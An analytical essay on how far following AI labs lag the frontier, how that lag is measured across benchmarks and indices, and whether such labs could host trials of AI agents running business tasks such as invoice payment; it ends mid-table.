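# Lagging AI labs as a place to test new ways of using AI agents in firms

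## Following labs, AI agents and what there is to test

A few companies train the large AI models that most AI products run on, and they do not all reach a given capability level at the same time. A *frontier lab* is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at a given date. A *following lab*, or laggard, is a developer whose best model matches what a frontier lab had some months earlier. The *lag* is the time between the release of the first frontier model at a given capability level and the following lab's first release at that level.

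The labels "frontier" and "follower" go out of date quickly. In October 2026 Meta launched models that it says can compete at the frontier, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. On traditional benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, they trailed only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly equalled the best models from OpenAI and Google, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. A few days later Meta released a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, which Lambert places behind two Chinese models from the summer. Because a company with a frontier model may also supply customers with a weaker one, anyone planning a trial has to consider the model as well as the company.

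Some followers keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Mistral, the leading European developer, was in that position in October 2026 because it had announced Mistral Large 4 but not yet released the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it an index score of 38, behind models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

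Those Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run them. Open-weight developers make up the largest group of followers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows four closed models at the top of the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 and four open ones directly below. Lambert counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one, excluding the October releases from Meta and the American start-up Reflection. Open-weight models are attractive for a trial because a firm can run a downloaded model on its own machines, where nobody else can alter it halfway through. Licences can still restrict use. Muse Spark Open's permits internal research and applications, but a company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta.

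Companies that build agents, often on other companies' models, are followers in a looser sense. *The Agent Labs Thesis*, an essay in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls them "agent labs" and names Cursor, Cognition and Sierra as examples. They sell finished agents, sometimes priced by result, and the essay says they are more interested in audit trails and human control than model developers are. The essay is enthusiastic about agent labs, but it acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp, since model developers run agent businesses too. An agent lab may have no lag in the sense defined above, because it can pay to use a frontier model as soon as the developer offers it to customers.

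### One invoice desk, run three ways

An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the ambitious example of telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Most firms would begin with more routine tasks, such as paying their suppliers.

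Suppose a wholesaler receives a few hundred invoices a week and has to read each one, match it to a purchase order, check that it has not already been paid, and pay it on time. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) divides this work among eight software functions, including separate ones for capturing an invoice, validating it, detecting duplicates and executing the payment. A firm that gives such work to agents must also decide what authority and budget they have, how they are organised, who checks them and who is responsible for the result. The tasks and these rules together form an *agent arrangement*, and the same model can work under very different arrangements.

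In the most cautious version, one agent reads and matches the invoices and a clerk approves every step. If a supplier sends the same bill twice under slightly different numbers, the clerk may notice before the firm pays. Little else in the firm has to change, since the clerk still authorises payments, but the clerk's speed limits how fast the desk can process invoices.

A second version puts a coordinating agent over several specialised ones, and people see only the cases that the agents cannot resolve. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a small test of a related design, in which checking agents could reject another agent's work. The task was to match nine invoices from three vendors against a summary of recorded expenses. One checking agent made the extraction step loop four times before the missing invoice numbers, which are needed to detect duplicates,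 appeared. The paper counts three extraction errors that looked correctly formatted and would otherwise have passed through. The test shows the mechanism, but nine invoices are far too few to estimate an error rate. Somewhat broader evidence that the organisation of the agents matters comes from Google researchers, who used financial-analysis tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that they found a coordinator with sub-agents performed 80% better than a single agent, while uncoordinated agents working in parallel performed 57% better.

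The boldest version gives the agents a budget. They decide when to pay bills, take early-payment discounts and query suppliers, and a manager reviews the week's work on Friday. The agents may pay a duplicate bill on Monday that the manager doesn't catch until Friday, if at all. The firm therefore needs a spending limit, a log the manager can read, and a named person responsible for losses.

Small automations already commonly let a model act without sign-off. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the automation tool n8n, found that most connect the model's output to an action without explicit human approval. It also notes that an approval step needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer does not respond. However, the workflow files cannot show how much the model decides on real inputs, and running a one-step automation is different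 from managing a budget.

### Why the answer has to come from firms

Which version is best can partly be calculated. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which each member of a chain of decision-makers may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The higher the ratio of a member's probability of correcting an error to its probability of introducing one, the later that member should act.

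As an invented example, suppose 10% of invoice records start out wrong. The clerk corrects 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones, a ratio of 30. The agent corrects 80% and spoils 5%, a ratio of 16. If the agent goes first and the clerk last, about 4.5% of records end up wrong, compared with 5.9% in the opposite order. If a newer model cuts the agent's spoiling rate to 1%, the agent's ratio rises to 80 and the better order reverses. Putting the clerk first and the agent last then leaves 2.1% wrong, compared with 3.1% when the agent goes first.

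So the right arrangement depends on error rates that a firm has to measure on its own invoices, and it can change with a new model. The rule covers only yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, and the sums above assume that the second checker does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may do so, within a firm and across firms. A coordinating agent that supervises copies of itself could therefore be a much weaker check than it appears on the organisation chart.

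A firm could estimate error rates from old invoices without changing how it works. Disruption to the firm is the harder obstacle. Bryan (2025) argues in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, that the most valuable agents disrupt a firm's *architecture*, meaning its relatively fixed features (communication norms, managers' skills, informal understandings with partners, and the laws and licences it works under). A worker can try out a chatbot alone, but cannot give an agent authority to spend the firm's money or persuade the auditor and the bank to accept it.

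Bryan ranks five challenges from easiest to hardest. First, a firm must explain the task to the agent. Second, it must make sure the agent really attempts the task. Third, it must find out whether the agent still succeeds once other people and other agents react to it. Fourth, the agent needs information and help from colleagues, some of whom may have reasons to withhold it. Fifth, vendors, customers and regulators must permit what the agent does. A laboratory test can address much of the first two, which Bryan regards as technical problems. The other three depend on people with interests of their own, whom a benchmark does not include.

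Bryan supports this with a historical analogy. A farmer in 1885 could foresee electric light in the kitchen and an easier drive to market, but the larger gains came from the tractor and the water pump. The tractor needed new ploughs, adjustable treads, grain silos, bigger farms and mechanics, and thirty years later many farmers had still not seen most of the benefit. The analogy can't be used to predict how long agents will take to deliver most of their benefit. It does explain why a firm learns rather little about the budgeted desk from a successful step-by-step one, since the cautious version leaves the architecture unchanged.

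*Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a research primer from Google DeepMind, contrasts agents that employees introduce piecemeal with agents that the firm designs centrally. Employees who build their own agents can hand off repetitive tasks and keep the work they find meaningful, but control over data may become scattered. Central design protects data better but often ties the whole firm to one underlying model. The firm more or less has to set up the budgeted invoice desk centrally.

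### Three delays that are easy to confuse

When people say that a firm is "months behind" in AI, they may mean any of three delays. The *release delay* is the time between a lab's first internal use of a model and the model's public release. The lag is how far a following lab is behind a frontier lab. The *adoption delay* is the time between a model becoming available to a firm and the firm having it in working use.

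Release delays vary a great deal. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and they think the period has since shortened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026. Selected partners got the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The general public got a model of the same class on 9 June (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), 105 days after the first internal use.

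The delay before public release may grow again. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may become more reluctant to release models that materially speed up AI research, since a release could help their competitors. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers have sometimes released models late in those places, or not released them there at all.

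The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models currently lag the frontier by about four months on average. This estimate measures from public release, so it understates the head start of a frontier lab's own staff. With four months added to the 105 days above, Anthropic's employees would have had Mythos-class ability for more than seven months before an open-weight model with an average lag matched it.

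The adoption delay is the hardest of the three to date, but it shows clearly in usage data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared use of Codex, OpenAI's agent product, with use of the chatbot ChatGPT. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output that OpenAI's own workers got from the two products. The share was 63.3% in client organisations and 16.5% among individual users. Johnston and colleagues reason that if capability alone drove adoption, use would be similar wherever the same model is available. They point instead to access to files, management expectations, skills and review processes. That fits Bryan's argument, but OpenAI's workers also have unlimited use and know the product unusually well, which may explain part of the gap. All of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, as employees or as paid contractors.

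The gap in AI use is also widening between firms with the same models. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top tenth of business customers by usage generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as the middle tenth in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. Grouping customers by usage would produce some gap in any month, but wouldn't by itself make the gap grow. Output volume is a crude measure of value.

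Perhaps the most telling case for an invoice desk is that of a frontier lab, OpenAI, whose legal, finance and recruiting staff moved to majority use of Codex only around April 2026, a year after its first release. Part of the delay was due to the product, which began as a command-line tool for programmers. But these office workers had every advantage of access, and they still took about three times as long as the following labs' present lag.

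### The proposal

That comparison makes testing at following labs initially plausible. If following labs soon have good enough models, and have more freedom or more reason to experiment than the leaders, people could try new agent arrangements first in those labs' own offices or at customer firms that run their models.

The obvious alternative is to test at the frontier. A firm can already rent a released frontier model and reorganise its invoice desk around it. Frontier labs also study themselves. According to Gonzalez's primer, Google DeepMind has offered its own organisation as a field site for some of the academic teams in a research programme it runs with Stanford. So following labs need some advantage beyond having a usable model.

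The proposal depends first on how far the lab's model lags on the work in question. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue. Matching invoices under a clerk's supervision probably requires less capability than those tasks, but running a budget unsupervised for several days may require more, and a lag of a few months could then decide the result. The proposal also needs an organisation that can get the model, wants to change its own architecture and has the authority to do so. It depends, too, on *safeguards*, the measures that prevent or limit harm from a model. These include the model's trained behaviour, the provider's filters and monitoring, and the controls of the firm that uses it. A firm that runs an open-weight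 model on its own machines has to supply the filters and monitoring itself before it gives the agents a budget.

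## Measuring how far behind a lab is

To measure a lab's lag, an analyst picks a measure of capability, looks up the score and release date of the lab's model, finds the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high, and calculates the time between the two releases. Every step involves a choice, and depending on those choices, the same model can come out less than two months behind or nearly seven.

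The measured lag also depends on the dates used, because developers often announce a model, open it to customers and publish its weights on different days. Epoch AI's table of models has two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. A follower that matches o3 is 117 days further behind when measured from the announcement. For a trial, the useful date is the day a firm could have started work with the model, which is the customer launch if the firm rents the model and the publication of the weights if it runs the model itself.

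### How Epoch builds its index

A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability. It can't distinguish good models once they all score close to 100%, and a very hard benchmark can't distinguish weak models that all score near zero. Testers also run different models on different benchmarks, so a simple average of scores would favor models tested on easier ones.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined from many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Each AI model gets one capability number, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The formula is

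expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and with a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. A model that did well on hard benchmarks therefore gets a high capability estimate even if nobody ran it on the easy ones.

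The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Each model had the top score when it was released, so the 20 points between them represent nearly fourteen months of frontier progress, or about three weeks per point during that period. Scores can change when Epoch refits the index to new results, so comparisons should use scores from the same edition of the table.

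A single number is also a good summary only if capabilities rise more or less together. If a lab's model is excellent at mathematics and poor at long agent tasks, its ECI score will fall somewhere in between and may not reflect how well it does either kind of work.

### A worked case: Kimi K2.6

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI score of 151.60, on 20 April 2026. The first model in Epoch's table with a higher score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and is dated 18 November 2025. GPT-5 (150.00, August 2025), GPT-5 Pro (150.21, October) and GPT-5.1 (149.71, mid-November) came earlier but scored slightly below Kimi K2.6. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

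Some models in the table have no score, and one of them could have reached the required score before Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 came out one day before Gemini 3 Pro, so it could add only one day to the lag. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came out on 1 August 2025 and would increase the lag to 262 days if its score were high enough.

Epoch also publishes a confidence interval for each score, and Kimi K2.6's runs from 148.44 to 159.28. GPT-5 had passed the lower figure by 7 August 2025, so the lag at that end is 256 days. At the upper end there is no lag, because no scored model had reached that figure by the day Kimi K2.6 came out. GPT-5.5 Pro reached it three days later.

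The spread is this wide partly because the frontier moves in jumps. The previous model in the series, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.22 in January 2026 and was 173 days behind GPT-5. If it had scored a tenth of a point lower, the first model to match it would have been OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, and the lag would have been 231 days.

The spread is also too wide, because the calculation varies Kimi K2.6's score while holding every other model's fixed, and the errors are probably not independent. Gemini 3 Pro's interval runs from 150.79 to 161.36 and GPT-5's from 146.38 to 157.62. Like Kimi K2.6's, both extend nearly eight points above the score and only three or four below it, probably because a different mix of benchmarks would raise all the top models' scores together. If Kimi K2.6's true score is 159, Gemini 3 Pro's is probably about 161, and Gemini 3 Pro still reached that level first.

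Epoch deals with this by comparing models in pairs. It draws benchmark results at random, with repeats allowed, refits the index to that draw, and checks which of the two models scores higher. It repeats this many times and treats the follower as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the draws. This rule produces the average lag of four months mentioned earlier. If Epoch instead required the follower's best estimate to be higher, the average would be six months. The average gap of eight points, at three weeks a point, comes to about five and a half months, which is closer to the stricter figure.

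The 5% rule is reasonable for deciding whether a difference is real, but it tends to make a follower with few or noisy results look closer to the frontier than it is, because the gap is harder to detect. Someone choosing a model for a trial should use the six-month version, or at least know which version a headline figure is based on.

### Lag at release and lag today

A model's lag keeps growing after its release because the model stays the same as time passes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the lag both at release and afterwards for the leading open-weight models. It counts lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

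Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, the same as the original Claude Fable 5. It was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. The highest score by then was 368, from Claude Fable 5.2.

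Lag at release measures how quickly a lab follows the leading labs, while lag today measures the age of the capability a firm would be using. A firm that started a trial with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1 March 2027 would begin 181 days behind. If it kept the model fixed for six months, as a clean comparison may require, it would finish about a year behind. Epoch's average includes some of this ageing because it uses the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, whether new or months old.

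The measured lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Suppose no frontier lab improved on its best model for a year, and a follower then matched the frontier. Raschka's rule would put the follower a year behind, even though no lab had a better model. Epoch counts from the most recent day on which the frontier was not significantly better, so it would put the lag at zero. The two rules give similar results when releases are frequent, but their results would differ more if frontier progress slowed.

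### Why one model can be 71 days or 16 months behind

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 23 July 2024, shows how far apart two defensible methods can be. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at release. That is exactly its distance from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out on 13 May 2024. The ECI has the two almost level, at 129.05 for Llama and 128.91 for GPT-4o. (Strictly, GPT-4o falls just short, and the first model to reach Llama's score is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 33 days earlier.)

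The figure of about 16 months is counted from the release of the original GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 scores 125.96, and no open-weight model in Epoch AI's table beat that until Llama 3.1 405B, which scored close to GPT-4o. People who wanted an open model as good as GPT-4 therefore waited about 16 months, even though a closed model as good as Llama had come out 71 days before Llama did.

A planner may need either number. If a firm already knows that its invoice desk works with a particular frontier model and wants to know when it can move the desk to an open-weight one, it needs the waiting time. This is the harder number to estimate, because some waits have not ended yet and an average that leaves them out will be too short. If the firm is choosing among models that exist today, it needs the lag measured backward from each of them.

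### How the choice of test changes the answer

A model's developer usually gives the smallest estimate of how far the model is behind the frontier. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched frontier models that were about two months old. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

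CAISI uses a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch, without slopes, and applies it to individual questions. It gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

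The gap was small on some tests and large on others. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of multiple-choice science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, they scored 74% and 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test, they scored 44% and 78%. In PortBench, an agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and earns credit for passing hidden checks.

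CAISI is a US agency evaluating Chinese competitors, so it has a national interest in the result. However, it committed to its list of benchmarks before it had results, so it could not choose benchmarks afterwards to make those competitors look worse.

The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on the eight benchmarks with private questions, and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions. These figures come from setting score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measuring how long after a closed model an open model crossed each one. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview crossed them in September 2024.

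The most likely explanation is that some followers tune their models to public tests or let test questions slip into the training data. If so, the gap on private tests is a better guide to how far behind they are on new work. The gap on real tasks may be even larger, because developers with many business customers also learn from how those customers use their models.

Some of the difference may be an artefact of measurement, though. Testers who want to keep questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups can make a model perform slightly worse. On a few private benchmarks, closed labs may have had some exposure to the questions, which would make their models seem further ahead than they are. All three reasoning benchmarks in the set were also private, so the effects of secrecy and subject matter are hard to separate. The estimate of eight to ten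 months could be somewhat too high, but only large errors would bring it down to the figure from public benchmarks.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, is a useful case because several testers examined it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with earlier models overall and in cyber work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber work. The lags below use release dates from Epoch's table.

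| Test | Comparable frontier model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, on Z.ai's own results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Under 61 days |
| Cyber, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 days |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 days |
| PortBench, CAISI | Below Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 131 days |
| All domains, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 187 days |
| Long simulated cyberattack, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 days |

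The implied gap differs most between the two software rows. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 just behind the newest Claude on standard coding benchmarks. But on a private test of the same general skill, GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

The two AISI rows are the most informative about agents. AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The long exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led in cyber work even when it was new.

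It seems plausible that lagging labs fall further behind as tasks get longer. But AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Only the planning problem would also affect agents processing invoices. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

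The lag is similar for newer models and in other subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index in October 2026. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

Some reported gaps in test scores can't be converted into a lag in time. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. That 44-point gap can't be converted into months without knowing when a frontier model first scored 32.2%. If scores on a test have just risen sharply, a large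 gap in points can be a short gap in time. On the general index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

Office work has had less attention than programming and hacking. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, Mozilla finds Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating. This is the largest such difference among the benchmarks the two models share, and under the usual formula for such ratings, it means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, Kimi K3 was half a point behind OpenAI's best model. Most of these scores come from the vendors, so they probably overstate the models' abilities, but they suggest that a model can match the leaders at programming without matching them at office work.

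### From months to length of task

The length of task a model can complete is easier for a manager to picture than a lag in months, which doesn't show what the weaker model will fail to do. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates horizons by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to models.

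Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the frontier's horizon doubles every d months, then L months ago it was shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d). A follower with a lag of L months has the horizon that the frontier had then, so

frontier horizon ÷ follower horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

Mozilla fitted a lag of 4.4 months to METR's data, with the time horizon of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is 0.8 of a doubling time, so the best closed model's horizon is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times the follower's. When the best closed model has a horizon of about 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the follower's is just under seven hours.

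The ratio rises quickly with both the lag and the pace of frontier progress. A lag of nine months, the middle of the range for private benchmarks, gives a ratio of 3.1 and cuts the follower's horizon to less than four hours. If frontier progress also sped up to a doubling every four months, the same lag would give a ratio of 4.8 and a horizon of two and a half hours.

The formula also assumes a steady lag, which requires both groups to double at the same rate. Mozilla's own fit has open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months, so the 1.74 figure can hold only around the time of the fit. That figure comes from a simplified calculation based on few open-weight models, so it is precise to about one decimal place at most.

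Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks that take less than eight hours. This overstates what most firms can rely on, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is several times shorter, and a firm that needs 99% reliability will be limited to tasks far shorter than either headline figure.

The horizon is also an imperfect measure for the invoice desk. Matching one invoice takes a clerk a few minutes, and both a follower's model and a frontier model can easily handle a task of that length. A week of running the desk is mostly a few hundred of these jobs, so a small difference in error rate will matter more than the horizon. With 300 invoices a week, a model that gets 99% right makes three mistakes and one that gets 97% right makes nine. The horizon becomes relevant when the agent has to follow a plan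 over several days, such as delaying some payments to afford an early-payment discount on others.

### Choosing a measure for a trial of agents

The most useful measure for a trial is agentic, close to the intended work, and private, so that no developer can have tuned a model to it. Among the tests described here, PortBench and AISI's long attack exercises are private and agentic, but they involve programming and hacking. GDPval-AA is closer to office work, though it can't cover a particular wholesaler's suppliers and purchase orders.

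A firm can apply the four-step procedure to its own records. It might take 500 old invoices for which it knows the correct handling, including duplicates and some with wrong amounts, and give the model the same tools it would have in real use, in a copy of the system where no money can move. It then runs the follower's model and several frontier models of different ages that their developers still offer. The oldest frontier model that does at least as well as the follower's model gives the lag on that firm's work.

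Five hundred invoices are enough to detect fairly small differences if the firm compares the models invoice by invoice, much as Epoch compares models within the same random draw. Suppose the frontier model gets 35 invoices right that the follower gets wrong, and the follower gets 20 right that the frontier model gets wrong. Invoices that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which model is better. The difference of 15 is about twice its standard error, which is the square root of 55, or about 7.4. This is reasonable evidence that the gap of three percentage points is real.

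The way a model is set up for a test can change its score by as much as a few months of progress would. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model on its own servers, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up worked. A firm should run the same check on the exact version it intends to use, since another hosting company's copy may behave differently.

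On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For the same money, a firm could let the cheaper model try twice or have a second copy check the first, which could make up for part of the lag on work where mistakes show up before they do any damage. This helps much less when a mistake is found only after the damage is done, as with a payment that has already left the bank.

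## How the lag has changed and how to forecast it

Someone planning a trial for next summer needs to know how far behind the lagging labs will be by then. They can estimate this from past lags, but the published series differ on whether the lag is shrinking, and one trend line that predicted a lag of zero has already proved wrong.

### Three averages from one research group

A 2024 report by Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months for the period since January 2026.

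The estimates fall steeply and then rise slightly, but most of the fall can't be real. The three-month average includes 2023 and 2024, the years the older report covered. Even if the lag had been a year throughout those two years and zero for the next ten months, the average would have been about eight and a half months. Epoch must have measured something different the second time. The older figure is probably closer to how long people waited for an open model to reach a given level, which for GPT-4 was about 16 months.

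The rise from three months to four could be due to the timing of releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind on Epoch's index when it came out in January 2026, and 255 days behind by 19 April. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and was 153 days behind. Release timing affects an average over five months a good deal, but it affected the October figure less because that was an average over nearly three years.

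The average gap was seven points in the October analysis and eight in the May one, but this doesn't settle whether the lag has changed. The May figure has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which includes the October average, and Epoch refitted the index between the two editions, so their points aren't equivalent. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for example, are about six points apart in the October edition and less than three apart in the May edition. On this evidence the lag has been roughly level, at three to four months on Epoch's lenient rule.

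### The cyber figures

The lag has narrowed most clearly in cyber work. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, released in April and June 2026, it measured lags of 4 to 7 months. AISI adds that these results do not predict whether followers will match the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were among the largest it had seen.

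Early evidence on those jumps is mixed. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview on 7 April as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so it came at most 136 days after Mythos Preview. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 scored only as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

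The two findings are compatible because a follower can acquire an ability without matching the leader's overall level. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued that such abilities would spread quickly.

### The forecast of zero for 3 December 2026

Around June 2026, the founder of the AI company Doubleword fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), a partly joking article, takes its title from this result.

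Dborin did not trust the line and repeated the calculation for each of the 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes for these models. The average lag across all 18 stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. Most of the improvement came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately.

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, so this is not an exact test of the line. But the lag was not zero, because no open-weight model matched the best closed one that day.

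A straight line was a poor choice for the lag. After reaching zero on 3 December, it puts open-weight models further ahead of closed ones every month, although much of the followers' speed comes from having a leader to follow. The doubling times that Mozilla fitted to METR's data, 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 for closed ones, have the same problem. At those rates, open-weight models would make up a lag of 4.4 months and take the lead about eleven months after the fit, but this forecast deserves no more confidence than the 3 December one.

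Progress in many fields is uneven, which is another reason to distrust long extrapolations. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, from superconductors to Formula 1 lap times, including 385 tasks in AI. In every field, records came in bursts separated by long quiet periods, and the longer a record had stood, the longer it was likely to last. In their model, a record that has stood for 100 attempts has about a 50% chance of surviving another 100 and about a 25% chance of surviving another 300.

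Yin and Wang's result suggests that the recent pace predicts the next release or two fairly well but the year after next poorly. The evidence is indirect, because they count attempts rather than months and study records rather than the labs trying to match them.

The direction of the lag depends on which series one looks at:

| Series | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) | Narrowing |
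| Artificial Analysis coding index, Dborin | 15 months | 1–2 months | Narrowing |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, Dborin | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months | Flat |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months (2023–25) | 4 months (2026) | Flat, or slightly wider |
| 17 public and private benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private (2026) | Widening |

Coding explains much of the disagreement. It is commercially valuable and easy to check automatically, so followers have good reason to concentrate on it. An index weighted heavily towards coding will therefore show them catching up. The flat and widening series are the safer guide for the invoice desk.

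### Individual labs are much less steady than the average

Since April 2024 the frontier has gained about 15 ECI points a year, so an analyst can convert any score into the date when the frontier's trend line passed it. The table gives the range for each lab's best model on that basis, up to February 2026.

| Lab | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
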